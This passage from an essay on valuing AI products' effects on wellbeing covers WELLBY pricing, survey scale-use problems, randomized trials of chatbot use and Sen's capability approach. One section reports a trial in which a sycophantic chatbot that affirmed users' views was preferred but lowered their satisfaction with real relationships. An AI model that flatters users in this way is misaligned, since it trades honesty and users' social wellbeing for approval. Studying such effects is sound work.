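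Choosing a different coefficient changes the value much more. The discussion paper describes a range of 0.35 to 0.50 as the most robust estimate of the long-run effect of income, citing a study of lottery winners by Lindqvist and colleagues. With a coefficient of 0.35, a point of satisfaction for a year would be worth around £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for a whole year of life. The Treasury rejected this as implausible and inconsistent with the values it already used. This reasoning is sensible for a finance ministry, which has to compare hospitals with roads, but it means that the £13,000 figure partly reflects earlier decisions about the price of health. The paper acknowledges that its approach may be conservative.

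The score of 1 for indifference to death, known as the neutral point, is also uncertain. The Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, asked 128 people in a pilot survey and got an average of 1.3, while a small British survey that it cites found about 2. Using 2 would raise the lower estimate to £11,700. The choice of neutral point matters more when a policy extends lives. Giving 100 people one more year each at a satisfaction of 6 yields 600 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but 100 if it is 5.

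Putting a monetary value on a WELLBY can reintroduce preferences. The Treasury's QALY value is based on what people say they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, so the lower estimate depends on stated preferences. The higher estimate is based on how satisfaction varies with income, not on people's choices, although the Treasury also calls the result willingness to pay. An analyst who only wants to compare two uses of the same budget can rank them by cost per WELLBY, which doesn't require a monetary value.

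### An AI product that people would pay for

Suppose 100,000 people use a free AI product. Each would pay up to £5 a month to keep it, and a good trial finds that it lowers their life satisfaction by an average of 0.1 points for a year.

| | Willingness to pay | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect per user | would pay £5 a month | 0.1 points lower for a year |
| Value per user | £60 gain | £1,300 loss |
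| All 100,000 users | £6 million gain | 10,000 WELLBYs, or £130 million, lost |

The loss is £100 million at the low end of the Treasury's range and £160 million at the high end, so the choice of price within that range doesn't affect the conclusion. An analyst should not subtract the £6 million from the loss. If the 0.1 points are the whole effect of having the product, they already include any enjoyment it gave.

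Life satisfaction and stated preferences do not usually disagree this badly. Anglian Water, an English water company, commissioned a study of how flooding affects its customers, and the Treasury guidance compares the results with what people said they would pay to avoid it. The estimated cost of sewage flooding inside a home was £145,220 per property using life satisfaction and £101,500 using stated preferences. For sewage flooding outside, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The gaps are large, but flooding is a harm by both methods, and no seller has a reason to make people want it.

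In this example, a loss of only 0.0046 points per user would cancel out the £60 gain, but no ordinary study could detect it. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, and nearly three million in each for a difference of 0.0046. In its guidance, the Treasury accordingly has less confidence in life satisfaction for marginal changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, than for frequent activities or a change in someone's situation. The measure might be suitable for evaluating an AI companion that someone talks to every evening, but it would not be suitable for a slightly better photo editor.

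### One person's 7 and another's

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that people use the scale in the same way. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some asked people to rate the wellbeing of a fictional person described in a short vignette. Others were visual, such as rating how dark a circle is from 0 to 100. If one person rates a circle 40 and another rates the same circle 20, they are probably using the scale differently.

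Almost all the differences fitted a pattern in which one person's answers were a straight-line function of another's. Two numbers can therefore describe how someone uses the scale compared with the average respondent. One, the shifter, moves all the person's answers up or down, and the other, the stretcher, spreads them out or squeezes them together. In an invented example, Ana and Ben rate three circles and then their own lives.

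| | Light circle | Medium circle | Dark circle | Life satisfaction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average respondent | 20 | 50 | 80 | | |
| Ana | 40 | 55 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Ben | 20 | 50 | 80 | 68 | 68 |

Ana's ratings equal 30 plus half the average respondent's, so her shifter is 30 and her stretcher is 0.5. Undoing both converts her rating of 65 to (65 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 70. Ben uses the scale as the average respondent does, so his rating of 68 needs no correction. After the correction, Ana is more satisfied than Ben, though her original rating was lower. The stretcher also affects changes, so a 5-point rise in Ana's ratings represents a 10-point rise on the common scale.

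With only a few calibration questions, estimates for individuals are noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues correct for scale use in averages and other statistics for whole groups. Among about 3,350 American online workers, they found large differences in scale use. Correcting for these differences barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic characteristics, but it did change several results for anxiety. Measured inequality in wellbeing fell by more than half once they allowed for both scale use and random error in the answers. The correction also brought people's ratings of their own height on a 0 to 100 scale closer to their height in ordinary units, which suggests that it removes real differences in scale use.

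Visual questions avoid the worry that people fill in a vignette with details from their own lives, but they can reveal only habits that carry over from one question to another. For example, someone might judge circles like everyone else and still think it boastful to call her life a 9. Benjamin and colleagues attribute about three-fifths of the variation in scale use to general habits. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, calls the small effect of the adjustment on most coefficients good news if it holds broadly, and asks whether it would hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys.

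A randomised trial of an AI product would remove part of the problem without any circles. Both groups would have similar shifters on average, so the shifters would cancel out when researchers compared the groups' averages. The stretchers would still affect the apparent size of the effect.

### When the scale moves

A trial cannot remove differences in scale use that the product causes. Benjamin and colleagues tested some people twice, a median of seven weeks apart. Nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted, but only about half of the variation in shifters did. Researchers who follow the same people for years often subtract each person's own average, which removes a constant shifter but not one that changes along with the thing they are studying.

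Other evidence of drift comes from people who give inconsistent answers. Suppose a man rated his life 6 both last year and today, but says it has clearly improved and remembers last year as a 5. He may have misremembered, or his idea of a 6 may have become more demanding. The Happier Lives Institute reports that Mark Fabian, and separately Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, found such inconsistencies between people's current ratings, memories of past ratings and sense of progress. Drift might also help explain the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, but long-term economic growth doesn't seem to raise the country's average satisfaction.

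Researchers can use these memories to correct for drift, and the OECD's extended module includes a question about satisfaction one year ago. But if people remember a colonoscopy without much regard to how long it lasted, they may not remember last year's satisfaction accurately either. Repeating the calibration questions in every survey would be safer, since the circles stay the same. According to the Happier Lives Institute, studies that have tried to correct for differences in scale use, between people or over time, have generally found biases too small to turn a positive effect negative, though it notes that other researchers dispute the methods. There is no similar evidence for AI products. A feed that shows someone enviable lives could, within months, change what she thinks a 10 looks like, while a control group without the feed kept its old scale.

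### Are the steps equal?

The WELLBY also assumes that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that, without this assumption or something like it, researchers could reverse virtually any finding from such scales. People's answers alone can't establish how large each step is. Suppose half of a product's users go from 7 to 10 and the other half go from 5 to 3. If all steps are equal, the average rises by half a point. If each step below 5 represents twice as large a difference in satisfaction as each step above it, the first group gains 3 and the second loses 4, so the average falls by half a point.

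Some findings are safe from this objection. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) give a test that cuts the scale at every possible point. If a product doesn't raise the share of people above any of these cuts, no stretching of the steps can make its average effect positive. The product in the last paragraph fails the test because fewer users now score above 4 but more score above 8.

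The test matters for the loss of 0.1 in the worked example. People answer in whole numbers, so an average loss of 0.1 cannot come from everyone's answer falling by 0.1. The loss passes the test if one user in ten dropped from 8 to 7 and nobody else moved, but it may fail if many users dropped and nearly as many rose in different parts of the scale.

Bond and Lang's objection would be less worrying if people saw the steps between points on the scale as roughly equal, so Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this with 1,268 people in the UK. They told a random half to treat the scale as linear and compared the two groups' answers. They also asked people to rate their height and weight from 0 to 10, and later asked for the actual measurements. Finally, they had people use sliders to show how far apart the steps seemed, and 42% left them equal. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single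 step accounts for the scale's whole range, the study's four methods gave values between 0.105 and 0.151. The methods gave different results for which steps were wider, but all indicated that people depart only mildly from equal steps.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced more than 30,000 coefficients (estimates of how much a score changes with something else, such as income) from over 80 economics papers. When they allowed any amount of stretching, they could reverse the sign of about 60% of the main results. When they limited stretching to what their experiment made plausible, they could reverse about 20%. They call the signs remarkably robust, which is fair as an answer to Bond and Lang, though a fifth of the main results is still a lot. Highly significant results and those from natural experiments and other strong designs were harder to reverse. Results that had only just reached statistical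 significance often lost it.

Comparisons of size were much less robust. The amount of income that makes up for unemployment could change tenfold under plausible stretching of the scale. Putting a money value on life satisfaction requires this kind of comparison, because it means finding how much income has the same effect as some other change. In the worked example, good evidence might establish that the product makes users less satisfied, but the figure of £130 million would still be little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even if it were ten times too high, the corrected figure of £13 million would be well above £6 million.

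### Contentment in bad conditions

Sen's objection to satisfied preferences applies equally to life satisfaction, because people who have adapted to bad conditions may also rate their lives highly. Suppose 1,000 women went through a programme like the one Nussbaum described, and their new discontent lowered each woman's score by half a point for a year. An analyst would record a loss of 500 WELLBYs, or £6.5 million at the UK price, even though the women would not want to undo the programme.

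Defenders can point out that adaptation is far from complete. The Treasury guidance lists bad health, unemployment and long-term illness or disability among the factors most consistently associated with very low wellbeing, and unemployed people are less satisfied than people in work even after researchers allow for their lower income. Life satisfaction therefore reflects a good deal of deprivation. Some apparent adaptation may also be a change in how people use the scale, as Benjamin and colleagues note. If someone's rating falls from 8 to 4 after an injury and is back at 7 two years later, she may have recovered most of her satisfaction, or she may now give a 7 to a life she would once have called a 5. Calibration questions could help to distinguish between the two.

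They could not answer Sen, though, because his objection is strongest when the contentment is real. The Happier Lives Institute notes that women report higher life satisfaction than men despite doing worse on many objective measures. Part of this gap may come from differences in how women and men use the response scale. The rest would be real satisfaction with worse conditions, and a government that allocated money by WELLBYs could then have less reason to improve those conditions. Someone who thinks that welfare consists in being satisfied with one's life should accept this result, but Sen would treat it as an objection to that view.

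### Is life satisfaction a kind of preference?

A person reporting her life satisfaction has to compare her life with some idea of how it should be going. The OECD describes her answer as a cognitive evaluation and lets respondents decide what counts as worthwhile. But her idea of how her life should be going is close to what Parfit called a global preference. On this argument, life satisfaction is preference satisfaction measured by a survey instead of by purchases. If AI products can shape what people want to buy, they can presumably also shape what people want their lives to be like.

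Economists have often deliberately linked wellbeing answers to preferences. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, found that some studies treat the answers as a measure of what people would choose if they were well informed and thought carefully, while others treat them as a measure of something narrower, such as how well a person's own life is going at present. This choice can greatly change the estimated cost of unemployment, which is a single sum if the answers cover only the present but a sum for every year if they cover a whole lifetime, making the total many times higher.

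To learn what people consider when they answer wellbeing questions, the researchers asked about 3,000 Americans one such question and then how much weight they had given to different parts of life, periods of time and other people. The weights on parts of life, such as health and family, correlated with the trade-offs people made in hypothetical choices. When answering the standard questions, people thought mostly about the present but gave some weight to the past and future. They gave the most weight to themselves, followed by their immediate family. Women and unemployed people focused more on the present and on their families than men and employed people did. These findings rest on the strong assumption that people know how they arrived at their answers.

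These results support a weaker version of the argument. People use many, but not all, of the same priorities when they rate their lives as when they make choices, and earlier experiments found that they sometimes choose an option they expect to make them less satisfied. People also rate their lives after living with a product, so their ratings reflect how their lives went with it, not just what they expected when they bought it. Life satisfaction can therefore reveal when people crave a product and then regret it, or when a product crowds out things they still care about. Parfit's addict, for example, could report in a survey that he would rather not be addicted.

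It fails when the product changes the standard as well. Suppose a woman believes that a good life needs close friends, has few, and rates her life at 6. She begins to spend her evenings with an AI companion and sees people even less. After a year she no longer thinks that friends matter much, and rates her life at 8. By her old standard it would now be a 4. Analysts would count a gain of 2 WELLBYs, worth £26,000, for each year the change lasts, while her old standard implies a loss of the same size. This is the problem of bundles P and Q applied to whole lives, and it can arise even if the company does not try to inflate her score.

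Calibration questions don't solve this. The woman sees circles as she did before, so visual questions would detect nothing. A vignette about a man with no friends might detect a change, since she would probably rate his life higher than she used to. But a researcher who used her new rating to correct her score would be treating a change in her values as a change in how she uses numbers, and would be judging her life by other people's views about friendship. The correction would be a mistake if she had learned from experience that she is happiest alone, but it might be appropriate if the companion had talked her out of wanting friends, and the researcher can't tell from her answers which happened.

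Of the three questions in the OECD module, the one about pain depends least on a person's view of a good life. The one about worthwhile activities depends on that view at least as much as life satisfaction does. If a company's users reported rising pain along with rising satisfaction, the company would need to explain why. This check may not help in the case of the woman with the companion, since she may feel no pain.

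### From choices to a verdict

In a market, people judge products one decision at a time, and those with more to spend count for more. The wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) instead uses each person's rating of her life as a whole, and a one-point change in that rating counts the same whether she is rich or poor. Using this rating respects people's judgement more than adding up how they feel from moment to moment.

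People rate their lives, however, not the product. As the Green Book explains, analysts using wellbeing valuation don't ask people how much a particular thing affected their satisfaction. They estimate the effect from statistical relationships, and they also decide how long it lasts, which other influences to allow for and what a point is worth. A user who would gladly pay £60 a year for the product could be told that it had caused her a loss of wellbeing valued at £1,300. She might reply that it had done her only good, and she might be right, since the 0.1-point loss is an average and some users may have gained. But her opinion of the product isn't used in the calculation.

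## What trials show about AI use and reported well-being

A user who says an AI product did her good is making a claim about what her life would have been like without it. Nobody can observe that for one person, but researchers can estimate it for the average user with a randomised trial. They give the product to some people, or take it away from them, and compare their answers to well-being questions with those of a control group. If they also record what people choose, or how much money people would want to give the product up, they can check whether choices and reported well-being agree.

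*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) found little research on how using chatbots affects well-being compared with not using them. One well-known trial compared text chatbots with voice chatbots but had no group that did not use a chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ordinary AI use by paying people to stop. Between May and July 2026, they ran a trial with 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites. Because the control group also quit for a day, everyone knew the study was about quitting, which made it less likely that only one group would try to give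 the expected answers.

The researchers preregistered their outcomes, publishing the list before they collected the data. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's scores are.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10, significant | −0.16, significant |
| Emotional state | not significant | +0.08, not significant |
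| General psychological well-being | not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Feeling competent | not significant | +0.18, significant |
| Feeling autonomous | not significant | +0.18, borderline |
| Social support | +0.10, significant | not measured |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18, significant | not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14, not significant | not measured |
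| Time spent working | −0.05, not significant | not measured |

Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness slightly. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. In daily surveys, the people who gave up AI also reported seeing more people than the other group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot. But when the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described little or no change, and about as many described an improvement.

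An analyst would have found a benefit from giving up AI by measuring loneliness, but not by measuring only mood. Failing to detect an effect on mood is weak evidence that AI use is harmless. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and most effects of everyday technology are probably smaller. Their follow-up estimate for emotional state is compatible with anything from a slight worsening (about −0.07) to a moderate improvement (about 0.22).

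The loneliness result has weaknesses too. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of those asked to give up AI for two weeks, probably because the control group stood to earn less than $6 for abstaining while the others stood to earn $80. Weighting the data to account for this difference in dropout gave similar estimates. Nearly a fifth of the people who stayed in the two-week group until the end had used AI at some point during the ban, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped fund the payments but had no part in the design or analysis.

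The trial gives limited information about how much participants valued AI. All of them had agreed in advance to stop using it for $40 a week, so they valued two weeks of access at $80 or less, and people who would have refused that offer were not in the study. Two weeks after the ban ended, the people who had quit for longer reported less AI use than the controls did. Among those who shared their ChatGPT records, however, use did not differ significantly between the groups.

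The longer people had held a ChatGPT account, the more their loneliness fell, compared with controls, when they stopped using it. How many minutes a day they normally used it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, trials that introduce a chatbot to new users may miss much of its effect.

### Facebook users who wanted payment to feel better

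The design of these trials comes from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants who deactivated it spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their subjective well-being rose slightly, they knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised.

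Yet the median user wanted about $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. By the usual reasoning, Facebook was making a typical user better off by about $100 a month, but the survey answers suggested that it was making her slightly worse off.

One explanation is that people want more from Facebook than a good mood. Someone may accept feeling a little worse in order to keep up with events, and the loss of news knowledge suggests that users who left did give something up. Another explanation is that people overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. The experiment offers some support for this, because people who had been off Facebook valued it less afterwards and continued to use it less. But a weakened habit would produce the same pattern, and in that case part of the original $100 reflected a manufactured preference rather than an ordinary mistake about how pleasant life without Facebook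 would be.

A much larger experiment confirmed a small effect on mood. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. About a quarter left their platform for six weeks and the rest for one. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. The average psychological intervention in a review they cite improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

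The researchers, some of whom worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, also found that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps on the same phone. The experiment therefore compared using Facebook with using other apps, and provides less evidence about the effects of reducing screen time. An effect of 0.06 on mood would have been too small to detect in a trial the size of Zhao and colleagues'.

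### AI companions and a mental health app

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, chatting with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

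The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It also assigned the chatbot to people who had not sought it out, and ten minutes a day is light use for someone attached to a companion chatbot.

People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no higher on a separate questionnaire about social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire missed, or they may have credited a product they liked with a benefit it hadn't produced. This is a reason not to rely only on users' own judgments of whether a product has been good for them.

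Longer studies have lacked random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users a year later reported lower well-being. These indirect associations between early use and later well-being, through later use, were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, and there was no significant direct association.

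Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to displacement, because people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. However, they measured all three at the same follow-up, so the order of events is unclear. Someone whose friends had moved away, for example, could have become unhappy first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. More than 60% of the original group never answered the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

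An AI product can also raise well-being, at least when it is designed to. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an app called Flourish to a random half of 486 students at three American colleges and put the rest on a waiting list as a control group. The app's chatbot asks users how they feel, then suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive affect. They also gained slightly in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster than the control group's. Their flourishing scores held steady, while the control group's declined.

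Flourish made no detectable difference to negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress. Students on the waiting list knew they were missing out, so part of the gain may come from the expectation of being helped. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it, so an independent replication would be useful. The result is still plausible and fits the findings on giving up ChatGPT, since Flourish encourages users to connect with other people, while a general assistant can remove a reason to ask a friend.

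### Choosing the chatbot that agrees

Companies can decide how readily a chatbot agrees with its users, and users' choices may push companies towards flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,364 American adults. For three weeks, most of them discussed personal problems with one of three versions of the same model. The sycophantic version affirmed their views, the neutral one took no side, and the challenging one raised objections. A fourth group had no chatbot.

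People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version and found it more helpful than the other two. But by the end, they rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They had not spent less time with other people. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by others, intellectual humility, or general mood.

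In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

A company would therefore build the flattering version if it relied on users' choices or on how they said they felt straight after a conversation. That version did worse only on the question about users' social lives. But the people who chose between the versions were a different group from those who became less satisfied, and had exchanged only a few messages with each version. Nobody knows whether users would still choose the flattering version after using it for three weeks and seeing their own scores.

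Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, users could have become less satisfied with their friendships even though their friends behaved as before. As with life satisfaction, the ratings alone don't show whether the friendships or the standard changed.

This trial comes closer than the others to showing that a product shaped a preference. People who had used the sycophantic version leaned less towards friends and family as a source of advice, relative to the chatbot, than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. But the shift appeared early and did not obviously grow, which would also be expected if people simply liked the sycophantic version more. To show that the chatbot had changed what people wanted from advice, researchers would need to see the preference persist, or spread to other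 choices, after people stopped using it.

### Products that users would pay to abolish

Choices can also mislead when nobody's tastes have changed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They analysed 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. A computer drew the payment at random, so students could not get more money by exaggerating their price.

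Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. When they imagined that the researchers had also offered to pay the other participating students at their university to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37. The researchers then let them choose between keeping things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including their own. The average user was willing to pay $24 to have all these accounts deactivated on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. The TikTok average rose to $43 when students who did not use the app were included, according to a policy brief from Brookings (2026), an American think tank.

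These answers are consistent if being left out is worse than taking part. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, the averages imply the following.

| | Value to an average TikTok user |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| She and the others use it | −$24 |
| The others use it and she does not | −$79 |

A student who uses TikTok would demand $55 to leave while everyone else stays, but she would be $24 better off if TikTok disappeared from campus for everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. An economist who valued TikTok by what each user would accept to leave would record a benefit of $55 instead of a loss of $24, because that method measures how much worse off she would be if she alone left.

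Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to deactivate everyone's accounts, while the median Instagram user wanted about $10 to agree to it. Many users had refused to join the study, and they probably liked the platforms more than those who took part. The mass deactivation never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants asked about Instagram put the chance of reaching that target at 45% on average. Answers to broader questions did not always match these valuations. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than would have paid for everyone to take a four-week break.

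When the researchers put the same questions to users of navigation apps, the average user wanted payment both to give the apps up alone and to have everyone give them up, so the students were not just expressing a dislike of technology.

Bursztyn and colleagues did not measure well-being, but they suggest that traps could help explain why people value social media highly even though it seems to harm them. This explanation fits the harm that a platform does to a whole campus, but it fits the Facebook trials less well because people in those trials left while most of their friends stayed. Someone in a trap should be worse off after leaving alone, yet those who left Facebook felt slightly better. They may have misjudged what leaving would be like, or the things they missed may not have affected their mood. Adults on Facebook may also be less afraid of missing out than students on TikTok.

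The experiment is not evidence of manufactured preferences, because a trap can catch people who are perfectly rational, know their own minds and have no trouble with self-control. Their preferences are a good guide to their welfare, provided that someone asks them about a world where nobody has the product. A defender of preference satisfaction can therefore accept the whole result and ask about that world. This remedy would fail if the product had manufactured the preference, because the user would still choose to keep the product. For example, the woman who had stopped caring about friends after a year with an AI companion would pay nothing to abolish it.

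Companies can profit from a trap without changing anyone's tastes, by making life worse for people who don't use their product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which marks out Android owners by showing their messages in green. Weak self-control also plays some part. Among TikTok users who wished it did not exist, a third said they still used it because it was addictive, while 40% mentioned the fear of missing out.

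Whether AI assistants create traps is an open question. Using one to plan meals puts little pressure on other people to do the same, so it is more like using a map than a social network. But a student whose classmates all write essays with AI may feel obliged to do so too, and might pay for nobody to have it. Researchers could investigate this cheaply by asking ChatGPT users both of Bursztyn and colleagues' questions, how much they would need to be paid to stop alone and how much they would pay for everyone to stop.

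### Effects that reach both groups

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from a few hundred people whose friends, employers and banks kept using it. A trial like this can't measure the effects AI has on everyone, because they are present in both groups and cancel out when researchers compare the groups. Suppose that AI makes jobs less secure and so lowers everybody's life satisfaction by 0.5 points, while using an assistant raises a person's own satisfaction by 0.1. The trial would correctly show that people are 0.1 points better off with the assistant, but it would not show that they are 0.4 points worse off than before AI arrived.

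The problem is especially serious for workers. Most participants in that trial used AI mainly for productivity, and those who gave it up did not work significantly longer or shorter hours. This is some evidence about the tool, but very little about how employees fare when their employer adopts it. Someone who stops using AI for a fortnight keeps the same targets, pay and worries about redundancy. Hours are also a poor guide to well-being at work, since the same eight hours can become duller or more interesting. Researchers could learn more from offices that adopt AI at different dates by surveying staff before and after each adoption, though they would still miss any effect on the wages of people who work elsewhere.

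The social effects on individuals also can't simply be added up to predict the effect on a whole town. People who gave up AI turned to relatives and colleagues, who were free to help partly because others weren't making the same requests. If everyone in a town gave up AI, they might have more company than the trial suggests, or they might tire of answering each other's questions.

Facebook's early history allowed a better comparison because the site opened to one college after another in 2004 and 2005. A study of that period, which Allcott and colleagues discuss in their larger experiment, found that students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their college. Because the study compared whole colleges, it could detect harm to students who never joined. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the size of the effect may not apply to the present site and is even less likely to apply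 to AI. Researchers can't make such a comparison when a company releases a chatbot to a whole country on one day, but they could when schools and employers adopt AI in stages.

The trials also lasted only two to six weeks, while friendships and social skills can take years to weaken. Ruan and colleagues warn that someone who sees fewer people because of AI might not feel lonely at first, even as she becomes less able to connect with others. A survey of how lonely she felt would not detect the change until she wanted company and found that she was no longer good at making friends.

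## What people are able to do and be: the capability approach

Amartya Sen's capability approach is to judge how people are faring by what they are able to do. Income and products matter because of what people can do with them. A record of people's abilities could show that someone was losing the ability to make friends before she felt lonely.

### From goods to a capability set

Sen set out the capability approach formally in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). He begins with the claim that a person's well-being depends on the sort of life they lead (quoted in *Sen on well-being*, 2011). Functionings are the things a person actually is or does, such as being healthy or taking part in public life.

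Suppose someone has a bundle of goods, x. The goods have characteristics, c(x), which don't depend on the owner. A bicycle, for example, is a means of transport whoever has it. The owner uses the goods in some way, which Sen writes as a function f, and the result is a bundle of functionings:

b = f(c(x))

In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen points out that two people with identical bicycles may differ greatly in how well they can get about if one of them is disabled. The bicycles have the same characteristics, but the disabled owner has fewer ways of using them. People may also be able to achieve the same functioning by other means. Leßmann, who applies the capability approach to sustainability, notes that a person can get about by bus if she has the fare and is able to use the bus.

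Now let X be all the bundles of goods a person could obtain, and F all the ways she could use them. Her capability set, Q, contains every bundle of functionings she could reach by choosing one of each:

Q = { f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X }

Each member of Q is a combination of functionings that she could have together. A new parent may be able to work full time or to stay at home with the baby, but no member of the parent's set contains both.

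Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how much someone can do with a given resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions. Someone with a fast metabolism needs more food than others to be equally well nourished. Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on their society.

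Suppose Lena and Omar have the same AI assistant, which works only in writing. Lena reads easily and is legally allowed to work. Omar can read very little and is seeking asylum in a country that bars him from paid work while he waits. The assistant can help people follow a doctor's advice, study for a qualification, or find and do paid work online. Neither has time for both studying and paid work.

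| | Combinations within reach |
|---|---|
| Lena | none; advice; course; work; advice and course; advice and work |
| Omar now | none |
| Omar, if the assistant could talk | none; advice; course; advice and course |
| Omar, if the law let him work | none |
| Omar, with both changes | the same six as Lena |

An economist who compared only their goods would call Lena and Omar equally well off. Permission to work would add nothing to Omar's set by itself, because he can't use the assistant. If the assistant could also talk, permission would add two combinations. A smarter assistant that still worked only in writing would add none. His set also wouldn't grow if he became resigned to his situation and said in a survey that he was satisfied.

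Comparing countries by functionings can also change how they rank. Sen reports that in 1984 South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and China had $310, yet life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 69 in China. Length of life is an achievement, but Sen also treats it as evidence of freedom, because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. Most functionings are harder to interpret. Someone who never goes out may like staying in or may be unable to leave, so surveys and indices of capability need to distinguish the two.

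### Why options that nobody takes can count

In standard consumer theory, a set of options is worth as much as the option a person picks from it, so losing the others would leave her no worse off. Sen disagrees. He compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, but the one who is fasting could. If the food ran out, he would still eat nothing, but no longer by choice, and Sen counts this as a loss.

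One way to include the loss is to treat choosing as a functioning. Another is to include the available options in the description of each functioning, writing x/S for choosing x from the set S. Going without food when food is available is then a different functioning from going without it when there is none. Sen calls these refined functionings.

Refining the options undermines a common test of rationality, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a large set also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Sen imagines choosing to read *The Times* when every newspaper is available, but refusing it if the government bans the others. The refusal is sensible, but it fails the test. Refining the options removes the inconsistency by treating *The Times* chosen freely and *The Times* as the only permitted paper as different options, but the test can then no longer rule out any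 choice.

Suppose two people leave their tax returns to an AI system, and only one of them could still do the job herself. She can check the result, and she can manage if the company withdraws the service. Her skill seems valuable only as insurance against the system failing. But a person does seem to lose something when someone else picks her religion or her husband, even if they pick the one she would have chosen.

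Sen also separates a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all the goals she has reason to pursue, including those that don't improve her own life. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, he argues that neither can be reduced to the other. He also distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, published in the Indian magazine Frontline, explains that combining the two distinctions gives four ways of assessing a person's position.

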